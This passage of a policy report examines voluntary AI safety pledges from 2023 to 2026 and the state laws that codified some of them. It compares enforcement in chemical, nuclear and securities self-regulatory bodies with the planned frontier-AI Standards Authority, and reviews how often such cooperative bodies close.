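The agreement sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so an audit could begin in January 2027 and still be going on two years later without any company missing a deadline. The order of the dates is also odd, because each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, so postponing it would not break the agreement.

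Reports disagree on how firm the deadlines are. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord nonbinding but said the meeting "adds heft" to it. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding, while Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary. The difference matters little in practice, because nobody has announced what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

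The accord has no penalties, but existing law might provide some pressure. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the task force. A company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned would risk an FTC case, though one that openly admitted being late would probably be safe.

Outsiders can begin checking on 1 January. The most useful things to ask each company are the auditor's name, who chose it, what it may inspect, when it will report and whether anyone outside the company will see the conclusions. A company that already pays an outside group to test its models could meet the first deadline without adding any scrutiny, by naming that group as its auditor.

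### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two more pledges followed within ten weeks of the White House accord. In one of them, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to have outsiders test AI models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

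The promise to share alerts could still become useful, because governments signed too and an alert could reach them as well as competitors. The signatories would first have to agree which incidents count as serious, who receives the alert and how quickly. The words "where appropriate" let each company decide whether a model needs outside testing, so the White House accord is stricter on this point.

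The Dumfries House Principles are even more general. King Charles III invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, and over the next two months the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts conferences on British-American relations, drafted ten principles. The signatories, who include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", that humans should stay in control, and that AI development should protect the environment. LaCasse reports that it isn't clear whether the principles bind the signatories in any way. The King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the drafting, so the companies treated the text as more than a formality. But a researcher scoring compliance would have to invent almost every indicator.

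Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three pledges in the autumn of 2026, while Microsoft signed those in Paris and Britain but not the one in Washington. Each pledge uses different terms for outside checks. A company that signs several pledges can choose which to mention when someone asks about its record. The signatories could prevent this by publishing a single yearly report on all their pledges, and a government hosting the next signing could make such a report a condition of attending.

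### Which promises became law

California was the first American state to write many of these promises into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The main duties under both laws, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes, fall mostly on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

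| Promise | Where companies made it | Later law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require it |
| Report on what a new model can do | White House 2023 | SB 53 requires a report at release |
| Protect model weights | White House 2023 | SB 53 requires the framework to describe how |
| Share information about dangers | White House 2023 | Incident reports to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
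| Help people recognise AI-generated content | White House 2023, Munich | California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark it |
| Outside testing or audits | White House 2023 and 2026 | SB 53 requires companies to disclose outside testing; Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | White House 2023 | No direct equivalent in SB 53, which protects employees who report dangers |
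| Use AI for society's greatest problems | White House 2023 | None |

Most of the promises that became law produce a document or a notice. An official can check whether a framework is on a website or whether a report arrived in time. It's much harder to write a law that requires companies to use AI for good causes.

SB 53 leaves each company to write its own framework, as the Seoul commitments did, but the company must then follow it or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The company must also publish and explain any important change to the framework within 30 days. In April 2025, before the law existed, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could still relax them under SB 53, but it would have to justify the change publicly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting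 companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. It adds that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

The laws resemble the pledges, but that doesn't prove the pledges caused them. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, a California senator introduced a bill requiring written safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The pledge and the first bill both drew on practices that a few companies had begun in 2023. The Seoul commitments probably made the second bill easier to pass, because by then a dozen companies had a framework and could hardly argue that writing one was impossible.

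### Whether pledges delay laws or prepare them

Critics of voluntary commitments can point out that the same companies keep making the same promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised outside testing in 2023 and outside audits in 2026, and in between they were under no general requirement to give outsiders access. Each new pledge draws attention that might otherwise go to whether the companies kept the previous one. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

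Companies have also used one set of commitments to argue against another. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. If California had agreed, a voluntary agreement elsewhere could have replaced a developer's legal duty to Californians, though companies have good reasons not to want 50 sets of state rules.

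It is harder to show that the September accord prevented a federal law. Duball calls the accord a stopgap while Trump still opposes legislation and Congress remains at an impasse. Trump had opposed new AI rules long before the lunch, and Johnson told reporters that agreement in Congress had been "elusive". There would probably be no federal law this year even without the accord. The accord could do more harm in 2027, if companies cite it as a reason for the new Congress not to act.

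The text does little to support that argument, since the companies themselves wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law. There is also some sign that Congress remains interested. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, calling for strong security standards for AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have each published proposals for regulation in recent weeks.

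The record so far suggests that pledges can lay the groundwork for laws when they make companies produce something a legislature can copy. The Seoul commitments did this in the 16 months between the summit and Newsom's signing of SB 53. The Munich accord left legislators much less to work with, because the companies reported in different ways and most of their duties only required them to try. The Dumfries House Principles will probably leave even less unless someone adds specific duties.

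By this measure the September accord is promising but unfinished. If the six companies' auditors publish comparable reports during 2027, Congress will have examples of what an audit costs, how long it takes and what it can find. If the reports stay inside the companies, lawmakers will learn little more than that the companies hired auditors. Illinois has already passed a law that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, whether or not the companies keep the promise they made in Washington. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first such state law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

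## Enforcing rules on members

None of the pledges that AI companies signed between 2023 and 2026 set a penalty for breaking it. An audit changes a company's behaviour only if somebody can impose consequences for a bad result. Other industries have tried several approaches. The chemical industry began with almost no penalties, nuclear operators relied on pressure from each other, and American stockbrokers can lose the right to trade.

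### Six sanctions

An industry body has six main sanctions, which run roughly from mildest to most severe:

| Sanction | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Private comparison with peers | Measurements that members accept as fair, and executives who mind coming last |
| Publication | Customers, investors or officials who read the results and act on them |
| Loss of access | A shared resource that the member needs and can't easily replace |
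| Fines | A way to collect from a member that would rather leave |
| Expulsion | Membership that is worth a lot, and a fair hearing |
| Referral to a regulator | A regulator with the legal power and the expertise to act |

It is risky for a safety body to punish a member by cutting off its access, because the member's users suffer too. It is safer to take away the member's votes or research money and keep sending it urgent warnings.

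A company that is free to leave won't pay a fine larger than its membership is worth, a limit that founders often overlook. Let M be the value of membership, G the gain from breaking a rule and p the chance of getting caught. The largest fine the body can collect is M, so fines deter a breach only if pM > G. Suppose a developer would gain $40 million by skipping a month of tests and has a one in four chance of getting caught. Membership would have to be worth more than $160 million for a fine to deter it. If membership is worth $10 million, no fine will deter the developer, even if the body catches every breach.

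Antitrust law also limits expulsion. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why. The Court held that the exchange had exposed itself to an antitrust claim by giving him no notice or hearing. A body that expels a competitor of its other members should expect a similar lawsuit and keep a written record of the evidence, the member's reply and the reasons for the decision.

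### Chemicals: rules without penalties

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. To stay in the association, companies had to accept a set of principles and follow six codes, on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies with local people. But each company assessed its own progress, and the association didn't publish individual results. It expelled no members for breaking the codes in the programme's first decade.

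Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the American programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database where plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their data covered about 3,600 plants, owned by members and non-members, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with an estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business. A plant expected to release 100 units that released 130 did badly by this measure.

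Pollution fell across the industry in those years. Members improved no faster than non-members, and they improved more slowly than similar plants. This doesn't prove that the programme slowed members' progress, because companies chose whether to join, and those that did were larger and dirtier to begin with. Some non-members may also have copied the codes, which would hide part of the programme's benefit.

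In a 2003 study, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared which companies joined four trade associations' environmental programmes. Responsible Care attracted the more polluting chemical companies, whereas a forestry programme whose association was prepared to expel members attracted the cleaner ones. Four programmes are a small sample, but a plausible explanation is that if nobody checks, a company with a bad record gains the most from the label and gives up nothing for it. The threat of expulsion therefore discourages companies that don't intend to comply from joining, even before any member is expelled.

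Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose to join. Their 2013 study used data from 1988 to 2001 and statistical methods meant to separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Neighbours and officials may have watched plants less closely because they were members. Or members may have measured their releases more carefully after joining and so reported more of them.

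The same two economists found a much better result for accidents, estimating that the programme had cut them by roughly two-thirds. An explosion injures a company's own workers, stops production and gets into the news, while a steady release of fumes may cost the company almost nothing. Rules without penalties seem to work where companies already lose a lot from failure and mainly need to learn how to avoid it. An AI forum of this kind might therefore be good at helping its members stop thieves from copying their models, but bad at getting them to reduce harms to other people.

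The association, which renamed itself the American Chemistry Council in 2000, later tightened the programme. From about 2005 it required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, at headquarters and at a sample of plants, and to renew the certificate every three years. It also began to publish some results company by company. Certification fixed the programme's most obvious weakness, which was that members assessed themselves. But the auditors check whether a company has a working system for managing risks, not whether it pollutes less than its competitors. The pollution studies above use data from before certification, so they can't show whether it helped.

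### Nuclear power: pressure from peers

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes experienced staff from other operators, watches the control room and maintenance crews, interviews employees and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the reports confidential, but at a yearly meeting the chief executives of all the operators learn how each other's plants did. An executive whose plant rates near the bottom must therefore face peers who fully understand what the rating means.

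The operators' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Companies therefore also have a financial reason to run their plants well.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees traced INPO's influence to operators' belief, after Three Mile Island, that one more serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. A careless operator therefore threatened the careful ones, which gave them a reason to inspect it and to accept inspection themselves. Operators also have a financial stake in each other's safety, because federal law requires all of them to help pay, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible operator's own insurance, now $500 million.

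Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for several years with little effect. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's leadership had to change, and its top executives soon left. By then the board had a strong reason to listen, because the company couldn't restart the plant until it satisfied the NRC.

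Safety improved. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, since the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators earned more when their plants ran without interruption. INPO and NRC inspectors also missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had, over several years, eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid.

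### Whether AI companies are hostages too

In 1979 most nuclear operators sold electricity in areas where customers had no other supplier, so they lost nothing by showing another company's engineers how they ran a plant. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, and an engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival could learn how it trains its models. An AI version of INPO would therefore need inspectors who don't work for any of the companies, and it would have to compete with those companies to hire people with the right skills.

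A rival's accident can also bring an AI company new business. If a serious failure at one developer moves $2 billion of business to a second, and new regulations cost the second $1 billion, the second company still comes out ahead and has little reason to police the first. It loses from the accident only if governments or the public turn against the whole industry. Peer pressure among AI companies is therefore likely to be strongest over catastrophic risks and weakest over ordinary failures, even though ordinary failures are much more common and would give the companies practice at correcting each other.

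Such a body can work even when its members compete. Since the late 1990s many American reactors have sold power in competitive wholesale markets, and INPO has carried on. But all reactors produce the same electricity, and INPO had nearly two decades to build trust before those markets opened.

INPO also had something definite to inspect, because engineers broadly agree on how to run a reactor safely. There is no settled science of testing frontier AI models, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Test results come without stated margins of error, and a certificate can go out of date when the company updates the model. They recommend continuous monitoring and certifying a company's processes rather than a single version of a model. This makes sense while the tests are poor, but a company can have good processes and bad results, and the chemical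 industry's certificates have the same weakness.

The financial tie would be easier to copy. AI companies could set up a joint insurance fund that pays for defined kinds of damage and that no member can leave at short notice. With six equal members, each would pay a sixth of the cost of another's accident, so each would want to know how careful the others were. A careless member would also pay only a sixth of the cost of the damage it caused, so it should have to pay a large first part of that cost alone, as a nuclear operator does.

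### How FINRA got its power

FINRA can make brokers pay fines because a broker that doesn't pay can't stay in business. In 1938, Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 1983, Congress has required almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join one, and FINRA is in practice the only choice. M in the earlier formula is therefore the value of the whole firm, so FINRA can deter breaches even when its inspectors catch only some of them.

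In 2011 an appeals court held that FINRA couldn't sue a former member to collect a fine of about $1 million, because Congress had never given it that right. FINRA therefore depends on its power to stop firms from trading if they don't pay, which works only on firms that want to keep trading. A voluntary body would need a contract that lets it collect fines, since its members could otherwise leave without paying.

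The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from the firms it punishes. This supervision limits FINRA, but it also makes the penalties possible. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably can't put a firm out of business before the SEC can review the decision, because a private organisation shouldn't have that much power alone. The SEC's supervision also gives many of FINRA's rules some protection from antitrust law that a purely private group of competitors wouldn't have.

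FINRA has the same basic conflict of interest as any body funded by its members. It deals with this partly by requiring more governors from outside the industry than from inside it. Nguyen and colleagues mention a worry about "composition drift", in which the outside governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest of their own. Strong powers also don't guarantee that a regulator will detect wrongdoing. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm repeatedly and missed the largest fraud in the industry's history. The fraud came to light in December 2008 only because Madoff confessed to his sons.

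### From a federal regulator to a private club

The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI began as a proposal for a body similar to FINRA. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed an organisation that every company with a frontier model would belong to. A frontier model would at first be defined as any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, until experts could write a definition based on what a model can do. Before each major release, a company would formally declare that it had followed its own published safety framework, and an independent auditor would check its compliance once a year. The company would have a chance to fix any problems the auditor found before the report went to the organisation in confidence. Google cited FINRA as one of the precedents for its proposal and noted that such bodies work under the "supervision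 (and ultimate veto) of a government agency".

The following month, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* added a timetable. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that the companies couldn't see in advance, and could coordinate a slowdown in development. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

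For a few weeks this looked possible. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a proposal like this, which the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was involved in developing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed on a body that could certify models and limit access to those it judged too dangerous. Staff from the three companies began meeting regularly in a working group.

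The White House drafted an executive order but never issued it. 李, in a Chinese-language account of the original report in The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, relays a report that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. A second Chinese report, also by a writer named 李, describes the draft order as effectively shelved by the end of the summer. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

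The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies had decided to go ahead without the government. They had been discussing a joint body before Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for one, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The body has a similar name and functions to the federally backed version, but without a law, no company has to join or submit a model, and the body can't stop anyone from selling one. It also has no regulator to supervise it, so coordinating a slowdown, as Hassabis suggested, would carry the same antitrust risks as any other joint delay.

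### What the three companies have and haven't decided

According to 李, the Authority would set rules on testing, incident reports and auditors, and would also spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. This could be its most useful function, because many of those promises are too vague for anyone to tell when a company has broken them.

The working group hadn't settled whether the Authority should test models itself or only certify auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models for the government. Some members thought it had too few resources for the growing number of tests and wanted to add more, but it was undecided how the two bodies would divide the work. The Authority would need only a small expert staff to certify auditors, but testing models would take a great deal of computing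 power and early access to unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues observe that companies grant such access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and can refuse it. They also warn that a body with access to every leading company's unreleased models would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

The group was considering well-known people to lead the Authority, including Sriram Krishnan, who was an AI adviser in the Trump White House until June; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, was among the candidates for scientific adviser. Nobody had yet approached some of the candidates. A former official from each party might help the Authority survive a change of government. But a famous chief executive with no power to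 punish members would be in much the same position as INPO was before the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

The largest gap is still in its enforcement powers, which Stan found undefined in September. By early December 2026, the three companies had apparently not announced a launch, chief executive, charter or list of members, but their target of the end of 2026 or early 2027 hadn't yet passed.

### Objections from those outside

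Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. AFP quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails, and that "the dispute is over who writes them". Smaller developers also worry about cost. A $2 million audit is trivial for Google but could equal a tenth of a small company's yearly budget.

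Open-model developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, would avoid the early burden of evaluation but can complain that they would have no part in writing rules that might later bind them. 李 reports that the working group didn't expect Meta or many open-model developers to be among the first companies it evaluated, although its standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. Hassabis had proposed giving open-source developers seats on the board, which would largely resolve this complaint, but the accounts of the September plan don't mention them.

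The exemption also weakens the Authority. If a developer outside it publishes the weights of a model as capable as the members' own, nobody can recall the copies, and the members' customers can switch to it. Sanctions after publication are useless, so the rules would have to apply beforehand, which requires the developer's agreement or a law.

Competitors who write standards also take on an antitrust risk. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable because volunteers on one of its committees had misused a safety code. One volunteer worked for a manufacturer whose rival had a new device, and the volunteers produced a letter in the society's name suggesting that the device was unsafe. The society had to pay damages although it gained nothing. If engineers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged whether Cohere's model met a standard, the Authority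 could face a similar claim. Independent staff should make such judgements, and a company should be able to appeal to people who don't work for its competitors.

Others object to self-regulation in principle. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that people who might benefit from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them, and that a government should make standards compulsory. OpenAI, one of the Authority's planned founders, took a similar position in June in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, which holds that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Both positions are compatible with the Authority if it is a temporary step towards a law. The founders could show that it is by committing in the charter to hand the Authority's standards to a federal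 regulator once one exists.

### The Authority beside the older bodies

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Members of the trade association | Every operator of a US commercial reactor | Almost every US broker that serves the public | Undecided; three founders |
| Who checks | The companies themselves | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | FINRA's own examiners | Certified outside auditors, possibly also its own testers |
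| Who sees the results | Mostly the company | The company, with ratings shown to all chief executives | The public, for most penalties | Unstated |
| Severest sanction in practice | None | Peer pressure, higher premiums and pressure on boards | Loss of the right to trade | Unstated |
| Government role | Ordinary environmental law | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC supervises and hears appeals | None |
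| Cost of leaving | Loss of the trade association's services | Loss of insurance and the regulator's confidence | The whole business | Probably some reputation |

The Authority would improve on early Responsible Care if it actually used outside auditors. But it looks much more like Responsible Care than like FINRA on the last three rows of the table, so Lenox and Nash's comparison suggests that the label will most attract the companies with the most to hide. The founders could reduce this risk by publishing the grounds for expulsion before anyone joins.

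Members could also make leaving more expensive without waiting for Congress. Each could pay a deposit, say $200 million, into an account controlled by an independent trustee, and lose part of it for each proven breach. The deposit would count towards M in the formula, and a member that left during an investigation would still forfeit it. If a breach had a one in four chance of being detected, a $200 million deposit would deter any breach worth less than $50 million. A startup couldn't afford that much, so the deposit would have to depend on revenue.

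Large customers could add to the pressure. If banks and government departments bought AI services only from companies in good standing with the Authority, expulsion would cost a member sales. Each buyer should decide this for itself, because an agreement among the members to shut out non-members would invite the antitrust claim that Gomez's word "cartel" implies. Nguyen and colleagues propose two further protections. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, and companies would commit their funding and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

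The Authority plans to certify auditors, but six companies will probably choose theirs before it has certified any. They are due to hire them by 31 December 2026 under the White House accord, which Zuckerberg and Huang supported after opposing the federal body. The Authority could still set conditions for members to renew their audit contracts, including a limit on how many years an auditor may serve the same company and a requirement to report serious findings to the Authority as well as to the company that pays for the audit.

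## Surviving shocks, handing over or closing

Rules on auditors and expulsion work only as long as the body that enforces them exists. There is no good count of how many safety collaborations between companies have closed. The best available evidence comes from organisations founded by governments and partnerships registered with the United Nations.

### How often comparable bodies end

Three studies provide base rates. Gray followed international economic organisations year by year. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) counted the endings of intergovernmental organisations of every kind. *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2015) reported on the partnerships between governments, companies and campaign groups that came out of the 2002 development summit in Johannesburg.

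| Study | Sample | What counts as dead or dormant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 70 economic organisations, 1948–2013 | Dead: absent from the standard yearbook or listed there as inactive. Zombie: still meeting, but with less trade between members than expected | About 52% alive, 38% zombies, 10% dead |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 organisations founded 1815–2005 | Dissolved, expired, merged, replaced, or inactive for ten years | 218 (39%) had ended by 2015 |
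| Pattberg and Widerberg | 340 partnerships, more than five years after they began | Little or no measurable output | About 38% |

In Gray's study, an organisation counted as alive only if it met at least once a year and its members traded with each other at least as much as their wealth, distance and common languages would predict. This test is strict, because an organisation with good staff can still fail it if a closed border cuts trade. It also misses useful work outside an organisation's original purpose. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade but turned to security in 1990, and many observers now consider its peacekeeping the most effective in Africa.

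Gray's 10 per cent and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. Gray recorded each organisation's condition every year, so one that worked for 30 years and then closed would count mostly as alive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded only whether each organisation had ended by 2015.

Many of the 218 organisations that ended passed their work on. Successors replaced 61, and 40 merged with another body or became part of one. Governments dissolved 58, and 48 faded away without a formal end. Only four closed because their founding treaty expired, so few founders had used an end date successfully.

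The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average. That figure understates how long a new one can expect to last, because it leaves out those that survived. The failure rate in the first decade is more useful to a founder. Of the 561 organisations in the sample, all of which had at least ten years in which to fail, 47 (about 8 per cent) ended within ten years.

The Johannesburg partnerships did much worse. Besides the 38 per cent with little or no output, another 86 partnerships did work not directly related to their stated goals. The published counts don't quite add up, but any way of combining them leaves 62 to 65 per cent of the partnerships either unproductive or doing something other than what they had promised. Few had the means to do more. About 30 per cent seemed to have staff, 23 per cent had an office and 15 per cent had a budget plan.

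### Why these rates fit companies loosely

Companies can leave a forum more easily than states can leave a treaty, and unlike states they can go bankrupt or be bought by a rival. Competition law also threatens agreements between companies but not treaties, so the 8 per cent rate is probably too low for a company alliance with staff and a budget.

The Johannesburg rate is probably too high for such an alliance. Registering a partnership at a summit required little and brought some publicity, which makes these partnerships more like pledges than like GIFCT. Hale and Mauzerall's *Thinking Globally and Acting Locally* also found that governments supplied most of their money and the private sector less than 1 per cent. Someone judging a pledge with no staff could reasonably start from the Johannesburg figure and expect more than half of such efforts to achieve little of what they promised.

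People who look only at well-known organisations will underestimate how often organisations close. Suppose that 2 of 20 famous organisations have closed, along with 37 of 80 obscure ones. The true closure rate is 39 per cent, but somebody who has heard only of the famous ones would estimate 10 per cent. Major international organisations do dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones, according to *The Death of Major International Organizations*, which identifies just 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

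The same bias affects advice on design. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that the large literature on why NATO survived the Cold War hardly covers the alliances that dissolved. If the alliances that dissolved had the same features as NATO, those features can't explain its survival. A founder who copies GIFCT's board structure because GIFCT has lasted makes the same mistake, unless bodies without that structure failed more often.

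Using data that included closed organisations, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with worldwide membership and several functions survived better than regional or narrow ones, probably because they could move to other work when one subject lost support. Technical and scientific organisations also closed less often. When they did close, it was often in peacetime, and a new body with a similar mandate frequently took over, probably because members wanted changes they couldn't make under the old organisation's rules.

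Competition between similar bodies is another danger. Gray argues that organisations with overlapping goals weaken one another by competing for the same talented staff and money. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suspects that such crowding explains many of the closures since the Cold War. This is a concern for AI safety because the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority all need people who understand frontier models, and those people can earn far more at AI companies.

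Losing a member ends an institution less often than might be expected. Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some kinds of withdrawal can hasten an organisation's end, but that the exit of a region's dominant state can prompt reform or make the organisation more resilient. GIFCT grew after X left, which fits this finding, although one case is weak support.

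### Four endings

The rates say little about what an ending is like for the people involved. Four efforts in technology ended in quite different ways:

| | What started it | Active | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker Working Group | A worm that infected millions of computers | January 2009 to about June 2010 | The worm's author went quiet and the volunteers tired | An emergency procedure for domain names, and the data |
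| Core Infrastructure Initiative | The Heartbleed flaw | April 2014 to August 2020 | A planned move into a larger body | A security badge for software projects and research on which ones matter most |
| Global Alliance for Responsible Media | Advertisements next to harmful content | June 2019 to August 2024 | A lawsuit by X | Shared definitions of harmful content, and the lawsuit |
| Election Integrity Partnership | Rumours about voting | July 2020 to the end of the 2022 elections | Lawsuits and congressional inquiries, or the completion of its work, depending on who tells it | Published reports, and one partner that carried on |

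### One worm and no plan for the end

The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008. It spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, because many people hadn't installed the fix. Every day, infected computers tried to contact 250 internet addresses that the worm generated by a formula. The worm's author needed to register only one of them to send commands to millions of machines.

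Researchers worked out the formula and registered the addresses first. The security company FireEye had used the same method in 2008 to hold off the Srizbi network of infected computers for about two weeks, but then ran short of money and lost control of it. If an address cost $7, blocking 250 a day would cost about $640,000 a year. The group that formed against Conficker avoided this expense by asking ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, to waive its fees. ICANN had never received such a request before, but it agreed, and most of the companies that register addresses didn't charge either.

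The Conficker Working Group included Microsoft, competing antivirus companies such as Symantec and Kaspersky, and university researchers. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how they worked. It relies on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft, but it discusses mistakes openly. The working group had no legal identity and little formal structure. It stored the data from infected machines at the Georgia Institute of Technology because rival companies regarded the university as neutral.

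The worm's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to get the bodies that run those domains to cooperate, and nearly all of them did. In March 2009 the volunteers twice missed an address they should have registered, and some computers received the new version as a result. But the author never used the network for a large attack. The worst known use was a month of spam and fake antivirus software that April.

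Nobody had decided when the work would stop. Members discussed an endgame on a call in February 2009 without settling it, and by the spring the national bodies were asking how long they would have to continue. Several members later named burnout as a main failure. When the Rendon Group asked members what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, they most often said to prepare for a longer effort. One specialist had skipped a six-month analysis of the worm's encryption because nobody expected the group to last that long.

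Members also considered taking on other malware and decided against it. No interviewee recommended a permanent organisation for all such threats, since each new threat would need different people. But they wanted a permanent set of tools, such as secure mailing lists, and a paid staff of no more than four or five for any group as large as theirs.

The group's exact end date is unclear. In a note included in Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's documents, the chair, Rodney Joffe, dates the work from late 2008 to June 2010. The Rendon Group's text is also dated June 2010, so that date may mark the end of the record rather than of the work. According to the archive, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit and founding member, kept monitoring infections.

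The group kept the network out of its author's hands but failed to clean the infected computers, more than five million of which remained when the study was written. *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, an analysis of data from the blocked addresses, still counted nearly a million infected machines six years after defenders had taken control of those addresses, although the attackers had abandoned the network by then. The most lasting result was probably ICANN's formal process for waiving fees in future attacks, which replaced a one-off favour and could run without the group.

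### From Heartbleed to the Open Source Security Foundation

On 7 April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that much of the internet used to encrypt its traffic. Attackers could use the flaw to read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, but the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations.

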